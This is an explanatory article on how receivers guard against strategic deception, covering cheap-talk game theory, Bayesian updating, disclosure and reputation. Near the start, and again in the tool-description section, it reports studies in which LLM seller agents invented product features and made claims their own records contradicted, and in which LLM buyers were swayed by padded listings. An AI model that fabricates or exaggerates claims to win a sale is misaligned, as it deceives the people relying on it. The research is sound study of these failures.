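# Receiver awareness of strategic deception: how agents that model a sender's motives resist manipulation

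## What a receiver is, and what it means to model a sender's motive

An agent engages in strategic deception when it makes a false or misleading claim and gains if another agent believes it. The agent that makes a claim is the *sender*, and the agent that must decide what to believe or do about it is the *receiver*. Either may be a person, a company or a computer program. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how receivers protect themselves. Much of that work compares receivers that take claims at face value with receivers that first ask why the sender would make them.

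A shopping agent is a program that runs on a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and browses and buys for a person. Companies already sell such agents, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). An agent might have a budget to buy a phone for a sailing holiday and find one listed as "fully waterproof". The agent cannot test this claim, and the seller earns nothing unless the agent buys the phone.

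The seller may be an LLM too. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated marketplace, built from real product catalogues, in which LLM merchants wrote the listings. The merchants were told to be honest but were under pressure to win the sale, and 63 to 80% of the attributes they added had no basis in the product's record. Four LLMs then acted as buyers and chose between an honest listing and a copy with invented features added. All four mostly chose the copy. Gemma-3-27B, the least credulous, chose it 80% of the time when it had a single invented feature.

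That last result is weaker evidence of gullibility than it looks. If two listings are otherwise the same, a feature with even a 20% chance of being real can tip the choice, so a sceptical buyer might also pick the padded listing. A better test is how much more the buyer will pay for the padded one. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) added one sentence to one of two matched products and raised its price until the AI model chose it only half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, "A popular choice" was worth 0.7% of the price, while a line about a best-selling model with over 10,000 customers was worth about 13%, or $17 on a $130 item. Some of that premium may be sensible, since popularity can indicate quality.

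The phone buyer can respond to "fully waterproof" in four ways: believe the claim outright, ignore it, *discount* it, or *audit* it. Discounting means moving one's belief less than the literal claim would warrant, or correcting for the bias one expects from this sender. Auditing means spending time, money or effort to check the claim against evidence that the seller does not control, such as a laboratory test. A *naive receiver* always believes. The naive agents in *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022), for example, have no means of telling an honest message from a dishonest one. An *aware receiver* chooses among the four responses according to what it thinks the sender is after.

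### Competence and motive

A sender may make a false claim because it does not know the claim is false or because it does not care. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) makes this distinction central to its account of how people judge what others tell them. The paper uses *vigilance* to mean checking a source and its message before accepting the message. On this account, a reliable informant must be competent, meaning that she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it with her audience. In the paper's example, Joan is a trustworthy guide to Japanese prints except when she has one to sell, because her motive changes even though her knowledge does not.

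Sperber and colleagues think a sender's motive is a larger problem than the sender's competence. On average, other people are wrong no more often than we are, so we can usually rely on their competence. But their interests rarely match ours exactly.

A sender can know the truth and still mislead, as Samsung's water-resistance advertising in Australia shows. The ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, sued Samsung's Australian subsidiary over nine advertisements that presented Galaxy phones as suitable for pools and sea water. Charging one of these phones while it was still wet could corrode the charging port and stop it working. Samsung Australia admitted misleading consumers, and the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$14 million. Its parent company had been trying to reduce the corrosion since before the phones went on sale. The corporate group therefore had the relevant knowledge, and a buyer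 who had asked only whether Samsung understood its own phones would have been reassured.

With AI sellers, researchers can measure dishonesty and inaccuracy separately. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had seller agents rewrite the descriptions of real data-collection tools, instructing them only to get the tool selected more often. Each seller saw a genuine output record from its own tool. Advertising a data field missing from that record counted as dishonest. Advertising a field that the tool returned for fewer than half of the test cases counted as inaccurate, regardless of what the seller had seen. For tools that collect Amazon data, sellers running on four of the five models ended with 0.9 to 1.6 inaccurate claims per description, and at most 0.8 that their own record contradicted. Sellers running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ended with 5.6 inaccurate claims and 4.7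 that their record contradicted. Ignorance can therefore explain some of the other sellers' errors but very little of Gemini's.

A speaker's motive has two parts: what the speaker stands to gain and how much the speaker cares about the listener. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* builds a formal model on this distinction. The two parts interact. A drug company's payment to a doctor is a reason to doubt the doctor's prescription, but a much weaker one if the patient is the doctor's own child.

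To judge either part, a receiver needs some *theory of mind*, a model of what the other agent believes and wants. This takes effort. Ideally a receiver would reassess its trust for each topic, audience and occasion, but Sperber and colleagues note that people often rely on general impressions, which are easier to form. They cite an experiment in which participants saw faces for a tenth of a second and rated how trustworthy the people looked. The ratings correlated at 0.73 with those made without a time limit.

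### Bayes' rule for a claim

For an aware receiver, modelling the sender's motive means estimating how often that sender would make the claim if it were false.

Suppose half of all phones on the market are waterproof. Sellers of waterproof phones always mention it. Sellers of the other phones claim it anyway 60% of the time. Out of 100 phones, 50 then carry a true claim and 30 a false one. The shopping agent is looking at one of those 80 listings, and 50 of the 80 are true, so its belief should rise from 0.50 to 0.625, or about 0.63. Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form:

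$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true}) + P(\text{claim} \mid \text{false})\,P(\text{false})} = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.63$$

A naive receiver assigns the claim a probability of 1. In effect, it does the same calculation with 0 in place of 0.6, as though no seller would ever make the claim falsely. The aware receiver also learns from silence. Because sellers of waterproof phones always use the word "waterproof", a phone listed without it must not be waterproof.

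The answer depends heavily on that 0.6. If sellers made the false claim only 20% of the time, belief should rise to 0.83. If they always made it, belief should stay at 0.50, because a claim that every seller makes, true or not, carries no information, so ignoring it is correct. Product descriptions are prone to this because they are often close to what economists call *cheap talk*, messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. In the Amazon market of Tang and colleagues, the Gemini sellers copied one another until their descriptions no longer distinguished the tools. Buyer agents mostly picked the first tool in a shuffled list, and their success rate fell from about 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from picking at random.

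The fabrication rate that Yang and colleagues measured is the share of added attributes that were false, whereas the 0.6 is the share of false attributes that a seller would claim. A buyer that knew the fabrication rate and could tell which attributes the merchant had added would not need Bayes' rule. It should believe each added attribute with a probability between 0.20 and 0.37.

A receiver could also estimate the 0.6 without modelling motives, from the sender's *reputation*, which is other agents' running estimate of how honest or reliable it is. A muddled but honest seller that mislabels 60% of its ordinary phones as waterproof deserves the same 0.63 as a liar with the same rate. Modelling motive as well helps the receiver predict when the 0.6 will change. The muddled seller will probably keep making mistakes at much the same rate whatever its commission. But if Joan built up her record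 while she had nothing to sell, it is a poor guide to what she will tell a customer.

### Two ways to be wrong

A receiver can err by believing a false claim or by rejecting a true one. In the phone example, a naive receiver believes all 80 claims and is wrong about 30 of them. A receiver that distrusts every seller rejects all 80 and is wrong about 50, so it does worse than the naive receiver if both kinds of error count equally.

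The two errors seldom cost the same. Say that a phone that survives the holiday leaves its owner $100 better off, and one ruined by water leaves its owner $200 worse off. The naive receiver now loses $1,000 over the 80 listings, and the distrustful one breaks even because it never buys. An aware receiver with a belief of 0.63 would not buy on the claim alone either, since it expects to lose $12.50 per phone. But it can see that a reliable $20 test is worth paying for. It tests all 80 phones for $1,600, buys the 50 good ones and finishes $3,400 ahead. Neither of the other receivers would pay for the test, because each is already certain of the answer.

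How much to spend on checking depends on the stakes. *Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026) describes a hypothetical market where buyer agents purchase verified facts a few at a time. An agent looking for a used car under £9,000 might pay £0.25 for a summary of the service history, then put £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car still looks promising. For a replacement belt costing £15 to £35, it would spend at most a few pence on checking. The prices are illustrative and nobody has tested the market, but the reasoning applies to any audit.

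*Trust calibration* means matching the weight given to a sender's claims to their real reliability. A receiver that distrusts everyone fails at this, just as a naive one does. Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust, and accept that no method sorts true from false without error. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same premise for AI agents, that neither blind trust nor complete dismissal works when some sources are reliable and others deceptive.

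Psychologists disagree about which error people lean towards. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued in the early 1990s that people first accept a statement and only afterwards, if at all, reject it. They showed participants sentences about invented word meanings, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When they distracted participants during the signal, the participants tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues doubt that this shows much about belief in general, since participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Other researchers repeated the experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance.

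When judging news, people tend to err towards doubt. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants distinguished true from false news well, rating true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. The extra doubt fell mainly on stories that went against the reader's politics, which looks more like political bias than good calibration. However, these participants knew they were judging accuracy, and people scrolling through a feed may be less careful.

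Efforts to stop people believing false claims can also make them doubt true ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports three online survey experiments on fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The worry is that the added scepticism extends to accurate information. A test of any defence against deception therefore has to include true claims as well as false ones.

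### What each kind of evidence can show

Game theory is one of four kinds of evidence on how much awareness helps a receiver. It can prove what ideal agents would do, given exact assumptions about what each one knows and wants. For example, it can prove that a receiver, however clever, can learn nothing from a sender that would make the same claim in every case. These proofs don't show whether real buyers and sellers resemble ideal agents.

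Computer simulations can follow many agents through long histories too complex to work out on paper, and can reveal side effects that nobody built in. The results depend on the rules the programmer chose. Enßlin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effects in their simulation may be artefacts of such choices.

Experiments with people can isolate a cause because researchers can vary only what participants know about the sender's motive and see whether their beliefs change. But the stakes are usually small, and the task often makes participants wary.

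Experiments with AI models let researchers control exactly what the receiver reads and repeat trials almost without limit, but even a large number of trials can cover a narrow range of cases. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials with only six pairs of products per condition, and they limit their conclusions to the models they tested. Results from simple materials can also overstate a model's ability. Wu and colleagues found that several LLMs weighed a speaker's motives much as a rational model would when they read short, clean scenarios, but the correlation with the rational model fell below 0.2 on real sponsored segments from YouTube videos.

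## What game theory says about a single claim from a biased sender

The shopping agent in the phone example knew that 60% of sellers without a waterproof phone would claim to have one. But sellers can change that rate once they see how buyers respond. We can use game theory to work out where this adjustment ends if each side knows what the other wants and responds as well as it can.

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender who knows the state of the world sends a cheap-talk message about it, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In the version most later work uses, the state *w* is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver picks an action *a* and loses (*a* − *w*)², so it wants *a* to equal *w*. The sender loses (*a* − *w* − *b*)², so it wants *a* to equal *w* + *b*, where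 *b* is the sender's bias, which both sides know.

For example, *w* might be the quality of a phone, *a* the quality that a buyer assumes when deciding what to pay, and the sender a reviewer who earns a commission. With *b* = 0.12, the reviewer wants the buyer to assume that a phone of quality 0.50 has quality 0.62. The reviewer doesn't want the buyer to assume a quality of 1, perhaps because disappointed buyers return their phones and the reviewer then loses the commission.

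### Why only vague language survives

If the reviewer's language were precise enough for the buyer to recover *w* exactly, the reviewer of a 0.50 phone could send the message for a 0.62 phone, and the buyer would act on 0.62. That is the reviewer's ideal outcome and exaggerating carries no penalty, so the reviewer would exaggerate about every phone and the language would stop being precise.

Vaguer claims can still be part of an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains *w*.

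The lengths of the intervals follow from one condition. When the receiver learns that *w* lies in a certain interval, its best action is the midpoint. A sender whose state sits exactly on the border between two intervals must be indifferent between their midpoints, since otherwise senders just to one side of the border would switch messages. With squared losses, indifference means that the sender's ideal action lies halfway between the two midpoints. For a border $t_j$ with neighbouring borders $t_{j-1}$ and $t_{j+1}$,

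$$t_j + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2} + \frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad t_{j+1}-t_j = (t_j-t_{j-1}) + 4b.$$

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it, so low claims are more precise than high ones. This fits the intuition that a biased sender is easier to believe when it admits something unwelcome.

Because each interval is longer than the last, only a few fit in the range. If the first of *N* intervals has length ℓ, their total length is *N*ℓ + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, *N* intervals fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. For *b* = 0.12, this quantity is 0.48 with two intervals and 1.44 with three, so at most two fit. The first is 0.26 long and the second 0.74. In effect, the reviewer calls phones below 0.26 "poor" and the rest "good", and the buyer acts on 0.13 or 0.63. A reviewer with a phone at the border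 wants the buyer to act on 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both.

The receiver's mean squared loss is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, for a receiver who hears nothing and always acts on 0.5. A smaller bias permits finer distinctions, allowing up to four intervals at *b* = 0.04 and seven at *b* = 0.01. At 0.25 or above, only one interval fits, and the sender can convey nothing. In one equilibrium, which always exists, the sender's words mean nothing and the receiver ignores them, so the theory limits how much a sender can convey but doesn't guarantee that it will convey anything. Sobel and Crawford show that, before the sender learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals.

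The buyer loses detail in this equilibrium, but its errors average zero, so the reviewer doesn't deceive it. The reviewer doesn't benefit from its bias either. Its mean loss is 0.035 + *b*², about 0.050, and would be only 0.014 if it could commit to telling the exact truth. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani point out in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (2007) that this logic implies a bank would separate its stock analysts from its investment bankers even if no regulator required it to.

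### A sender that simply adds its bias

Real senders may not behave this way. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models in the sender's role mostly reported the state plus their bias. Three kinds of receiver would fare as follows against a sender that always reports *w* + 0.12, if we ignore that some of these reports would exceed 1.

| What the receiver does | Its action | Its mean squared loss |
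|---|---|---|
| Ignores the message | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Believes it literally | *w* + 0.12 | 0.014 |
| Subtracts the bias | *w* | 0 |

The naive receiver loses less than half of the 0.035 that an ideal receiver loses in the two-interval equilibrium, and does better than the ideal receiver for any bias below about 0.29. This is because the vagueness that comes from mutual suspicion hurts the receiver more than exaggeration does. Believing the report amounts to letting the sender choose the action, and a sender with a small bias chooses fairly well.

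Subtracting 0.12 recovers *w* exactly, but only while the sender doesn't expect it. A sender that expects it will report *w* + 0.24, so the subtraction leaves *w* + 0.12. If the receiver then subtracts 0.24, the sender moves to *w* + 0.36. Nothing in the model stops this escalation, because the sender faces no greater penalty for reporting a large number than a small one. On a scale that ends at 1, the reports cluster at the top and no longer distinguish one phone from another, much like the Gemini sellers' tool descriptions in the Amazon market.

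### Naive receivers put a brake on exaggeration

The escalation stops if some receivers are naive, because too much exaggeration would push those receivers further than the sender wants.

For example, a stock analyst might forecast prices for a large audience and want its average response to exceed the true value *w* by *b*. Because a stock price has no upper limit, the analyst can exaggerate by any amount. A share *n* of the investors takes each forecast literally, while the rest know how much the analyst exaggerates and subtract it. If the analyst adds *k* to *w*, naive investors act on *w* + *k* and aware ones on *w*, so the average is *w* + *nk*. This equals the analyst's target of *w* + *b* when *k* = *b*/*n*, and any further exaggeration would push the average too high.

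The answer is the same when the sender faces one receiver that is naive with probability *n*. Suppose the sender usually adds *k* and considers adding a little more, ε. An aware receiver still subtracts *k*, so its action rises from *w* to *w* + ε, closer to what the sender wants. A naive receiver's action rises to *w* + *k* + ε, further beyond what the sender wants. The sender's expected loss is

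$$(1-n)(\varepsilon-b)^2 + n(k+\varepsilon-b)^2.$$

The sender has no incentive to move away from ε = 0 when the slope of this expression is zero there. That requires (1 − *n*)*b* = *n*(*k* − *b*), which again gives *k* = *b*/*n*. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) derives this result for a single receiver, and Kartik and colleagues derive it for both cases.

Aware receivers lose nothing, since they recover *w* exactly. Naive receivers lose (*b*/*n*)², so each receiver who becomes aware increases the loss for those who remain naive. For example, the analyst may want investors to overvalue a stock by $12 on average. If all of them are naive, each overvalues it by $12. If half are naive, those investors overvalue it by $24, and if one in ten is naive, the naive investors overvalue it by $120.

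The average response is $12 too high in every case, so awareness leaves the audience's total error unchanged and concentrates it on fewer people. Under squared losses, where one error of $24 is worse than two of $12, the average loss across the audience rises from *b*² to *b*²/*n*. The bank also loses its reason to separate its analysts voluntarily, since it gets the market response it wants whatever the mix of investors. Kartik and colleagues see this as a case for making the separation compulsory, which would protect naive investors without harming aware ones.

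Discounting a claim by a rule of thumb doesn't protect receivers either, except to the extent that the sender fails to anticipate the discount. Kartik and colleagues consider receivers who suspect exaggeration but use such a rule instead of working out what the sender is doing. Suppose the less sophisticated investors always subtract $10 from a forecast. An analyst who knows this adds $10 more, and by the general formula the investors' error is still *b*/*n*.

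Full awareness also requires knowing the analyst's bias and the share of investors who are naive. If an investor believes that half the audience is naive when only a quarter is, they will subtract only $24 from a forecast that the analyst inflated by $48. Kartik and colleagues note that the analysis doesn't require any receiver to be naive, as long as the sender believes, perhaps wrongly, that one could be. An aware receiver may therefore do better if the sender underestimates its awareness.

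### When the scale has a top

Most rating scales have a maximum, so a reviewer can't add *b*/*n* to the score of an excellent phone. In an equilibrium that Ottaviani and Squintani worked out for this case, the sender reports *w* + *b*/*n* for states up to a cutoff, and aware receivers recover those states exactly. If more than a quarter of receivers are naive, every state above the cutoff gets the top rating. If fewer are, the range above the cutoff splits into intervals, each 4*b* longer than the last, as in the original model, and the messages for these intervals are all close to the top rating.

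Their formulas give the following mean squared losses for *b* = 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last row is the two-interval equilibrium from before.

| Share naive | Exaggeration | Cutoff | Loss, aware | Loss, naive | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.88 | – | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.025 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.006 | 0.118 | 0.040 |
| 0% | – | – | 0.035 | – | 0.035 |

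When 30% of receivers are naive, each naive receiver loses 0.118, more than the 0.083 it would lose by ignoring the reviewer. If one of them learned to correct the ratings, its loss would fall to about 0.006. But aware receivers also do worse as the share of naive receivers falls, because naive receivers keep the ratings informative. Each receiver therefore has a reason to become aware, even though an entirely aware audience is worse off than an entirely naive one.

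Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that teaching people about biased advice can reduce the information that reaches them. They think it may be better to reduce the bias itself, for example by cutting ties between experts and the interest groups that pay them. A smaller bias lowers the exaggeration and raises the cutoff, which helps both kinds of receiver.

This is one equilibrium among several. Ottaviani and Squintani also prove that Sobel and Crawford's intervals can remain an equilibrium when only a few receivers are naive, but this requires aware receivers to hold the odd belief that an unexpectedly low message means the state is unusually high. A laboratory version by Cai and Wang, which Ottaviani and Squintani discuss, provides some evidence for the equilibrium with exaggeration. Senders with a large bias chose the highest available message 57% of the time, and messages bunched at the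 top were less informative than low ones. Even so, the messages carried more information than the original model allows.

### Penalties for lying and for misleading

A guilty conscience or a fine for lying can limit exaggeration in the same way as a naive audience. Kartik and colleagues assume that every receiver is aware and that the sender incurs a penalty of *k* times the square of its exaggeration. On a scale that starts at 0 and has no top, the exaggeration is zero at the bottom and approaches *b*/*k* further up, so *k* has the same role as the naive share did earlier. Receivers can recover the state exactly for any positive *k*. But a smaller *k* leaves the sender with a larger total penalty, close to *b*²/*k*. With *b* = 0.12, that is about 0.014 when *k* is 1 and 0.144 when *k* is 0.1. The sender can't gain by telling the truth instead, because receivers expect exaggeration and would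 discount an honest report.

The law can penalise making a false statement or leaving someone with a false belief. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models the two penalties separately. The sender wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible, but incurs a *lying cost* for departing from the literally correct message and a *deception cost* for leaving the receiver with a wrong estimate. The literally correct message is itself imperfect. For instance, a job applicant's grades reflect luck as well as ability, so even faithfully reported grades measure ability imprecisely.

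A higher lying cost therefore reduces exaggeration but makes reports less informative, because the sender sticks more closely to the flawed official measure. A higher deception cost has the opposite effect on both. The sizes can be large. Take a sender that knows the state exactly and an official measure whose noise varies as much as the state does. With the deception cost held at 1, Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas give:

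| Lying cost | Average exaggeration (standard deviations of the state) | Share of the receiver's uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 1% |

Raising the deception cost to 10 while keeping the lying cost at 1 also leaves only 1% of the uncertainty, with an average exaggeration of 0.9. This is why Bertomeu and Cheynel favour heavy penalties for misleading people and some tolerance for literal untruth. The lying cost can't fall to zero, however, because the exaggerated but readable reports would then disappear and only Sobel and Crawford's intervals could carry information. In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) finds the same jump at zero when the cost is for departing from a standard that only the sender can see, such as an analyst's own valuation model.

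Tolerating lies looks much less attractive if some receivers are naive. Every receiver in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model knows how to correct for the exaggeration, but a naive reader of a report inflated by nine standard deviations would have been far better off with the noisier, more literal one. Enforcing a deception cost is also harder, because a regulator must establish what the audience believed as well as what the sender said.

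### When the two sides want opposite things

The reviewer and the buyer at least agree that a better phone should fetch a higher price, whereas two opposing armies agree on almost nothing. If one army sent its enemy an informative message about its plans, the enemy would use it to do better, and any gain for the enemy is a loss for the sender. In equilibrium, the message is therefore uninformative and the receiver ignores it.

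Armies nevertheless fool each other. Before D-Day the Allies stationed a dummy invasion force in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais. The Germans concentrated their defences there, but the Allies landed in Normandy. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) explains such cases by assuming that each side may be fully rational or may reason less deeply, and that rational players take this into account. In some of the model's leading cases, rational players exploit the less rational ones and are never fooled.

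A receiver that knows the sender is hostile can still be deceived. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) takes an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the dreadful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a bluff, takes the Huarong Road and runs into the ambush. He understands Kongming's motive but misjudges how many steps ahead Kongming is thinking. A receiver that always inverts the messages of an opponent with directly opposed interests is as easy to exploit as one that always believes them.

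*When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) studies what happens if nobody reasons about the opponent. In its game, a sender sees a coin toss and reports it truthfully or falsely, and a receiver believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins if it gets the right answer, and otherwise the sender wins. Each player sometimes compares its result with that of another player in the same role, and copies the other player's strategy if the other result was better.

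In an infinitely large population, lying spreads whenever more than half of receivers believe, and belief declines whenever more than half of senders lie, so the shares of liars and believers cycle around 50% indefinitely. In a finite population, chance soon eliminates one strategy in each role, which can leave every sender lying and every receiver believing. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the population's size.

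The role with less at stake is more likely to win, where the stake is the difference between what a player gets for winning and for losing. Players copy more readily when this difference is large, so the high-stakes role changes faster and tends to settle on a single strategy first. The slower role can then switch to whichever strategy beats that one. If receivers lose much more by being fooled than senders lose by a failed lie, the senders are likely to win. This result depends on players copying blindly. Receivers in this model can't consider what a particular sender wants or remember who lied to them.

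### Facts that the receiver can check

Some claims come with proof. For example, a phone maker might hold a laboratory certificate that rates a phone's water resistance from 0 to 1. The maker can publish or withhold the certificate but can't forge it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied this kind of disclosure in 1981 and found that a sceptical audience can force the sender to disclose everything.

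Suppose buyers assume that a phone with no published score is average, at 0.5. Every maker with a score above 0.5 then publishes. Buyers who realise this lower their estimate for phones without published scores to 0.25, so makers with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 publish as well. This continues until only the worst phones have no published score, and buyers can infer low quality from a maker's silence. Buyers' suspicion therefore leads makers to reveal their scores, whereas in cheap talk it makes senders' claims vaguer. The argument requires buyers to know that the maker has a certificate and that publishing it costs little. Buyers must also be suspicious of silence, which people in experiments often are not.

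Awareness has the opposite side effect here too. Let a share *n* of buyers naively treat a silent phone as average, while the rest correctly work out the average score of the phones that stay silent. A maker that wants the highest possible average estimate withholds any score below a cutoff *c*. At the cutoff, publishing and silence must give the same average estimate, so

$$c = 0.5\,n + (1-n)\frac{c}{2}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad c = \frac{n}{1+n}.$$

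If every buyer is naive, sellers withhold the certificates for half of all phones. That share falls to a third if half the buyers are naive and to 9% if one in ten is. A naive buyer's mean squared loss also falls, from 0.042 to 0.040 and then to 0.019. Aware buyers make silence unprofitable for more sellers, who then publish certificates that naive buyers can also read. With unverifiable claims, by contrast, each additional aware receiver increased the exaggeration that naive receivers faced.

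Verified facts can still mislead if the sender chooses which ones to show. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) consider a business school that wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises pay. In their example, the degree doesn't raise pay. Ability and social skills make people more likely both to get an MBA and to earn more. A naive receiver accepts any story that fits the data, so the correlation between MBAs and pay is enough to convince them. A sophisticated receiver accepts a story only if the data rule out every alternative.

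The school can persuade even the sophisticated employee by adding true data on work experience. Experience and MBAs are unrelated in general, but related among people with the same pay. The only causal explanation that fits this pattern using just those three variables is that experience and the MBA each raise pay. The employee checks the data and reaches this conclusion, but goes wrong by never considering a cause that the school left out. To show that the degree has no effect, the employer would have to reveal every common cause of MBAs and pay. Revealing only the role of ability would leave a correlation that still looks like an effect of the MBA.

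## What game theory says about repeated claims, earned trust and audits

A receiver that deals with the same sender many times can compare each claim with what happened afterwards, and it can also audit a claim before acting on it. Most of the one-off games allowed neither check. But a sender that expects to meet the receiver again may tell the truth now so that a later lie succeeds.

### Telling the truth in order to lie later

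*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver that doesn't know its sender's motive. The sender may be a friend, which wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, which wants the opposite. An enemy can gain the receiver's trust by telling the truth while little is at stake, then exploit that trust by lying when the stakes are high.

A two-round example shows how much an aware receiver can do about this. A shopping agent asks an adviser whether a cable is genuine, and later asks the same adviser about a phone. Half the advisers are friends, which always tell the truth, and half are enemies, which gain whatever the agent loses. Genuine and fake items are equally common, and the agent learns after each purchase whether the adviser lied. For each item, the agent chooses a probability that it is genuine and loses the stake times the squared error, so its best choice is its honest estimate.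 The stake is 1 for the cable and *D* for the phone.

An enemy that lies about the cable reveals itself as an enemy, and the agent then acts on 0.5 for the phone whatever the enemy says. An enemy that tells the truth about the cable may still fool the agent about the phone. But enemies can't all follow the same plan. If they all told the truth about the cable, the agent would learn nothing about the adviser from a true message and would still act on 0.5 for the phone, so enemies would gain nothing by waiting to lie. If they all lied about the cable, the agent would take a true message as proof that the adviser was a friend, so a single enemy that waited to lie could fool the agent completely about the phone.

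In equilibrium, an enemy therefore tells the truth about the cable with some probability *u* at which both plans pay the same. By Bayes' rule, a true message moves the agent's belief in a friend from 0.5 to 1/(1 + *u*). Setting the payoffs of the two plans equal gives

$$u = D\left(\frac{1}{(1+u)^2} - \frac{1}{4}\right).$$

| Stake on the phone | Chance that an enemy tells the truth about the cable | Belief in a friend after a true message | Agent's average loss as a share of the total stake |
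|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 0.76 | 21.5% |
| 10 | 75% | 0.57 | 23.3% |
| 100 | 96% | 0.51 | 24.8% |

The more the phone is worth, the less the agent learns from a true message about the cable. Even ideal awareness gains little here over ignoring the adviser, which loses 25% of the total stake. With a phone stake of 10, the aware agent loses 2.56 on average and an agent that ignores all advice loses 2.75. Awareness does avoid the much larger losses of agents that trust their advisers. A naive agent loses 5.5 to enemies that know it is naive, since half of its advisers lie to it twice. An agent that trusts each adviser until it catches a lie loses almost as much, 5.0, because every enemy tells the truth about the cable and lies about the phone.

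Advice is more useful when enemies are rarer. If 80% of advisers are friends, the aware agent's loss falls to 1.6. But every enemy now tells the truth about the cable, because the agent already trusts advisers enough to make it worthwhile for an enemy to wait and deceive later. A true message about the cable therefore doesn't help the agent tell friends from enemies, and its belief that the adviser is a friend stays at 0.80. The agent still benefits from accurate advice about the cable, even when it comes from an enemy. Sobel used this to explain why long relationships can work without binding contracts.

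### How much a track record proves

The same reasoning applies to longer records. Suppose a receiver starts at even odds between friend and enemy and then observes *n* true messages. If an enemy lies with probability *x* in each round, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{friend} \mid n \text{ true messages}) = \frac{1}{1+(1-x)^n}.$$

A record of true messages is evidence that the sender is a friend only to the extent that an enemy would have been tempted to lie in those rounds. If the receiver starts at a probability of 0.50 that the sender is a friend, and an enemy would lie half the time, ten true messages raise that probability to 0.999. If an enemy would lie in only one round in ten while building trust, the same ten messages raise it to 0.74, and the receiver would need 66 to reach 0.999. If an enemy would never lie while building trust, the probability stays at 0.50 however long the record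 grows.

A true message from one tempting round can therefore outweigh many from easy rounds. A true message in a round where an enemy would lie nine times out of ten is as much evidence as about 22 true messages from rounds where it would lie one time in ten. If one of the ten messages had come from the more tempting kind of round, the belief would be 0.96 instead of 0.74. A buyer reading a seller's history should look for the sales on which a dishonest seller would have wanted to cheat.

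A receiver that can choose the stakes may be able to create such tests. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, studied this in a game where the receiver, rather than the sender, has the hidden motive. For example, a manufacturer recommends prices to a retailer that may secretly prefer different ones, and stops giving useful advice once the retailer reveals its bias. When the possible conflict is large, the best arrangement for both sides is to start with small decisions and raise the stakes over time. The stakes rise at a rate that leaves a biased retailer indifferent in every period between taking its preferred price now and keeping its reputation for later. A biased retailer sometimes takes its preferred price, so each period in which the retailer doesn't is evidence that it is unbiased. The greater the possible bias, the smaller the initial stakes and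 the faster they grow.

### Receivers that know only the average

To use a track record well, a receiver has to know when an enemy would lie. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) assumes that receivers often know only how a type of sender behaves on average across many situations. These receivers have accurate averages and apply Bayes' rule to them correctly, but they mistakenly treat the average as though it described every situation.

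Suppose enemies tell the truth for ten rounds and lie for the next ten. A receiver that knows only how often enemies lie on average would correctly believe that they lie half the time, but after ten true messages it would put the chance that the sender is a friend at 0.999, when the right answer is 0.50. The receiver would therefore have almost no doubt left when an enemy first lies. Some people playing the sender in laboratory games use a similar tactic.

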